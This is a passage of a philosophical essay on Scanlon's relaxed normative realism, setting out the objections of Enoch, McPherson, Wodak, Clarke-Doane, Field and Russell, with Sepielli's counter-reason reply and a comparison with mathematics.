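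Their most vivid example concerns magical elves who live in a part of the universe that has no effect on ours. We could describe these elves in precise, consistent detail without contradicting science. By Scanlon's criterion, it seems true that the elves exist. Scanlon considers the general worry that his view makes it too easy for things to exist. He answers that the standards of a domain settle whether its objects exist, and that the remaining question is whether we have any reason to care about them.

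Enoch and McPherson think this sets aside a fair question. People who wonder whether there are elves want to know whether elves exist, not only whether talking about them is useful or interesting. If usefulness decided the matter, we would also have to ask whether 2 and 2 would still have made 4 if arithmetic had been useless. Scanlon would certainly say yes, since he doesn't think truths about numbers or reasons depend on our interests. But he then has to explain why elves are different, and our having no reason to care about them doesn't explain it.

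The same problem arises within ethics. Enoch imagines a community that uses the idea of a "counter-reason" much as we use that of a reason. Its members act on counter-reasons and criticise people who ignore them, but they think it obvious that an action's causing you pain is a counter-reason *for* doing it. If their talk is coherent and consistent with science, their claims seem to be as true as ours. McPherson argues in *Against Quietist Normative Realism* that relaxed realists cannot explain what makes one set of standards the correct one. Mathematicians can accept several geometries, but a realist about reasons can't so easily accept the standards of a community that seeks out pain.

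Wodak goes further, objecting that if this kind of realism were correct, we could create reasons from nothing. If a truth about reasons requires only coherent standards, it seems we could produce new truths by inventing new standards.

Scanlon replies that the conflict is an illusion, because conclusions about counter-reasons would contradict ours only if they were about reasons, and they are not. Enoch and McPherson accept that there may be no contradiction, but say that this misses the point. Suppose a community sorts things by whether they are "grue", meaning green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Its members could say many true things, but they would still be dividing up the world badly. Enoch and McPherson want to say something similar about people who follow counter-reasons. Scanlon can say that there is a *reason* not to follow counter-reasons, but people who follow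 them can say that there is a counter-reason not to follow reasons. The two sides are then like people absorbed in different novels, neither of which fits reality better.

Sepielli, in *Quietism and Counter-Normativity*, gives a better answer on the relaxed realist's behalf. It turns on how much the meaning of "counter-reason" determines about which actions there are counter-reasons for. "Generous" has something built into it, since nobody who understands the word would apply it to a person merely for hoarding money. "Reason" seems to have very little, or nothing. Sepielli considers three possibilities:

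- If neither "reason" nor "counter-reason" has anything of this sort built in, the two words do the same job, and we can use ordinary ethical thinking to work out what counter-reasons there are. We will conclude that pain is a counter-reason *against* an action, and that the other community is misapplying its own word.
- If "counter-reason" has a link to pain built in and "reason" has nothing comparable, the two can conflict, but "counter-reason" has less authority.
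- If both have something built in to the same degree, relaxed realists cannot show that ethics is objective. Sepielli thinks this is very unlikely.

In the first case, Sepielli treats rival truths as an ordinary disagreement in which one side is wrong. He admits that he can't show this from neutral ground, since the other community could use the same argument to conclude that we are misapplying "reason", but he doesn't think relaxed realists ever promised a neutral proof. His reply also conflicts with Eklund's suggestion, which McPherson takes up in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, that two words could play the same part in guiding action and still correctly apply to different things. Sepielli has to deny this for words with nothing built in.

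More traditional realists are not clearly better off. Enoch says that counter-reasons do not exist, and McPherson suggests that they lack a special normative status that reasons have. But Clarke-Doane points out that Enoch also believes in a great many properties, so it is hard for him to exclude the property of being a counter-reason. Believing in a robust moral reality helps only if that reality favours one set of standards over the others, and Enoch's opponents will ask how he knows which one it favours.

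Relaxed realism also helps less with the access problem than its defenders hope. Scanlon thinks the worry comes from imagining that reasons exist in some place outside space and time, and he says that "the spatial metaphor has simply gotten out of hand". But Field's version of the problem does not depend on such a place, and Enoch and McPherson suggest that it may even be harder to solve if the truths have no objects. If wrongness had effects, for example, those effects could help to explain how we know about it.

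### How good a model is mathematics?

All these views draw support from our confidence in mathematics. But Field can agree that there are infinitely many primes by the standards of mathematics, just as Oliver Twist lived in London by the standards of Dickens's story. So a claim can meet the standards of its domain without being true, unless something makes mathematics different from a story. Enoch and McPherson point out that Scanlon relies on such a difference but does not explain it.

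Bruce Russell finds a related ambiguity in Scanlon's book. Sometimes the standards of a domain seem to determine what is true, and sometimes only what we are justified in believing. If they determine only justified belief, they leave open what makes the beliefs true, and Scanlon hoped to avoid answers like the Platonist's, that the beliefs match mathematical facts. If they determine truth, nobody could reach a false belief by following them perfectly. That is plausible for checking a proof from agreed axioms, but much less so for weighing judgements about cases against moral principles, which someone could do carefully and still be wrong.

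The usual reply to Field is that science needs mathematics but not Dickens. Scanlon cannot easily use this reply, because he rejects the indispensability argument. He thinks it would show that mathematics is useful but give us no reason to believe that numbers exist. For him, mathematical reasoning alone justifies mathematics, just as reasoning about reasons justifies claims about reasons. This puts the two subjects on the same footing, but gives up the support that the five-step argument takes from science. Someone who is unsure whether ethics is more than an elaborate human story will learn from Scanlon that ethics, like mathematics, should be judged by its own standards. This will reassure them only if they already think that meeting a subject's own standards is enough for truth, which Field denies about mathematics.
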